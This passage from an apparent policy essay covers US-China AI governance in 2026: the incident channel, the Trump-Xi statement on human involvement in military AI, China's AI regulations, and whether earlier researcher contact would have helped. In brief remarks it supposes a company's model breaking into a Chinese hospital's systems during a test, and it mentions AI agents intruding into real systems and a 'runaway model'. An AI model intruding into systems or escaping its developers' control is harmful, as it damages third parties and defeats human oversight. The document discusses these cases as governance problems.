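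By mid-November, public statements still didn't make clear who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American company's model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. If only threats to national security count as incidents, the company may decide it has nothing to report, and the Chinese authorities may mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government.

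The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had approved the operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military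 AI* that by the end of the month neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

### Statements and binding commitments

None of these steps has produced a public, legally binding limit on what either country may build.

| Date | Step | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Nothing specific |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | A political promise, with no means of checking |
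| February 2025 | China's safety association | No tests or limits for developers |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Setting up a channel, with no published rules for using it |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Unclear, since no text explains it |

China's binding rules on AI mostly address dangers other than catastrophic risks. A 2022 regulation requires conspicuous labels on synthetic images and video. The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the safety of their services, and Singer and colleagues describe these assessments as focused primarily on politically sensitive content. China can clearly impose obligations on its AI developers when its leaders want to, so the lack of such obligations for catastrophic risks is better evidence of its priorities than any speech.

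The speeches still have some value. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements by Chinese officials and prominent experts from 2023 to July 2026. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that China would take part. The strongest example in the collection is from a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. Officials can cite a sentence like that when they propose a regulation, and Chinese researchers can cite it when they apply for funding.

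Chinese leaders have said much less about what they would give up. They usually call for rules through the United Nations, where agreement is slow. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Like China, the United States supports safety in general but opposes the measures that would set it back most. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks doing so would help China, as the Associated Press's Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026).

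### Whether earlier contact would have helped

The mid-2010s may have been a missed opportunity for cooperation on safety. Chinese and American researchers were increasingly writing papers together, the US government had not yet imposed its broad controls on AI chips, and few politicians in either country paid much attention to AI. The people who would later run China's main laboratories were already senior professors or executives. Inviting a few dozen researchers a year to relevant meetings would have cost very little.

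The history of China's safety association supports this view. If contact with foreign experts in 2023 helped Chinese scientists make their case at home by 2025, the same contact in 2015 might have helped them do so years earlier. They would then have had more influence when the government was drafting its 2017 plan, which did not aim to have the first AI laws or the ability to control security risks until 2025.

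Contact may also be useful without friendship or agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an incident channel doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. With named contacts and agreed procedures, they can establish what has happened before either side misjudges the other. In Chow's article, former American officials argue more from self-interest, saying that talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Such insight would have been less useful in 2015, when Chinese laboratories published nearly everything of importance.

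The first argument against early talks is that there was little to discuss. Safety research on modern AI systems barely existed in 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of its founding papers, appeared in 2016, and nobody had a method for testing whether a model was dangerous. Government officials who met then could have agreed that AI should be safe, but the Chinese government was willing to say that without a meeting.

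Contact between experts has had a mixed record since then as well. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) draws on seven years of unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security, which began around 2019. The talks probably made later official meetings easier because some of the participants already knew each other and the subject. They didn't prevent the chip controls, the dispute over distillation or the decline in joint research. The incident channel came only after AI agents had started breaking into real systems, which suggests that visible accidents influenced governments more than years of talks did.

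A channel also helps only if someone answers. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the new mechanism is easily achievable but doubts that it will reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. He also notes that it leaves out the private sector. A company is likely to know about a runaway model hours or days before its government does.

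Safety research in China grew in the same years as the summits and open letters, but the spread of language models probably explains more of the growth than this contact does. Language models gave researchers everywhere new failures to study, and safety research grew even faster in India, which had no comparable series of dialogues with American scientists.

Earlier contact would most likely have produced more Chinese safety researchers, sooner, and more people on each side who knew whom to call. It is much less likely that it would have produced a binding agreement. Professors could not have promised restraint on behalf of companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which didn't exist yet, or of governments that had not decided what they wanted. Still, contact would have required very little, and so few people have experience on both sides that even a handful more might have helped when the governments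 finally started to talk.
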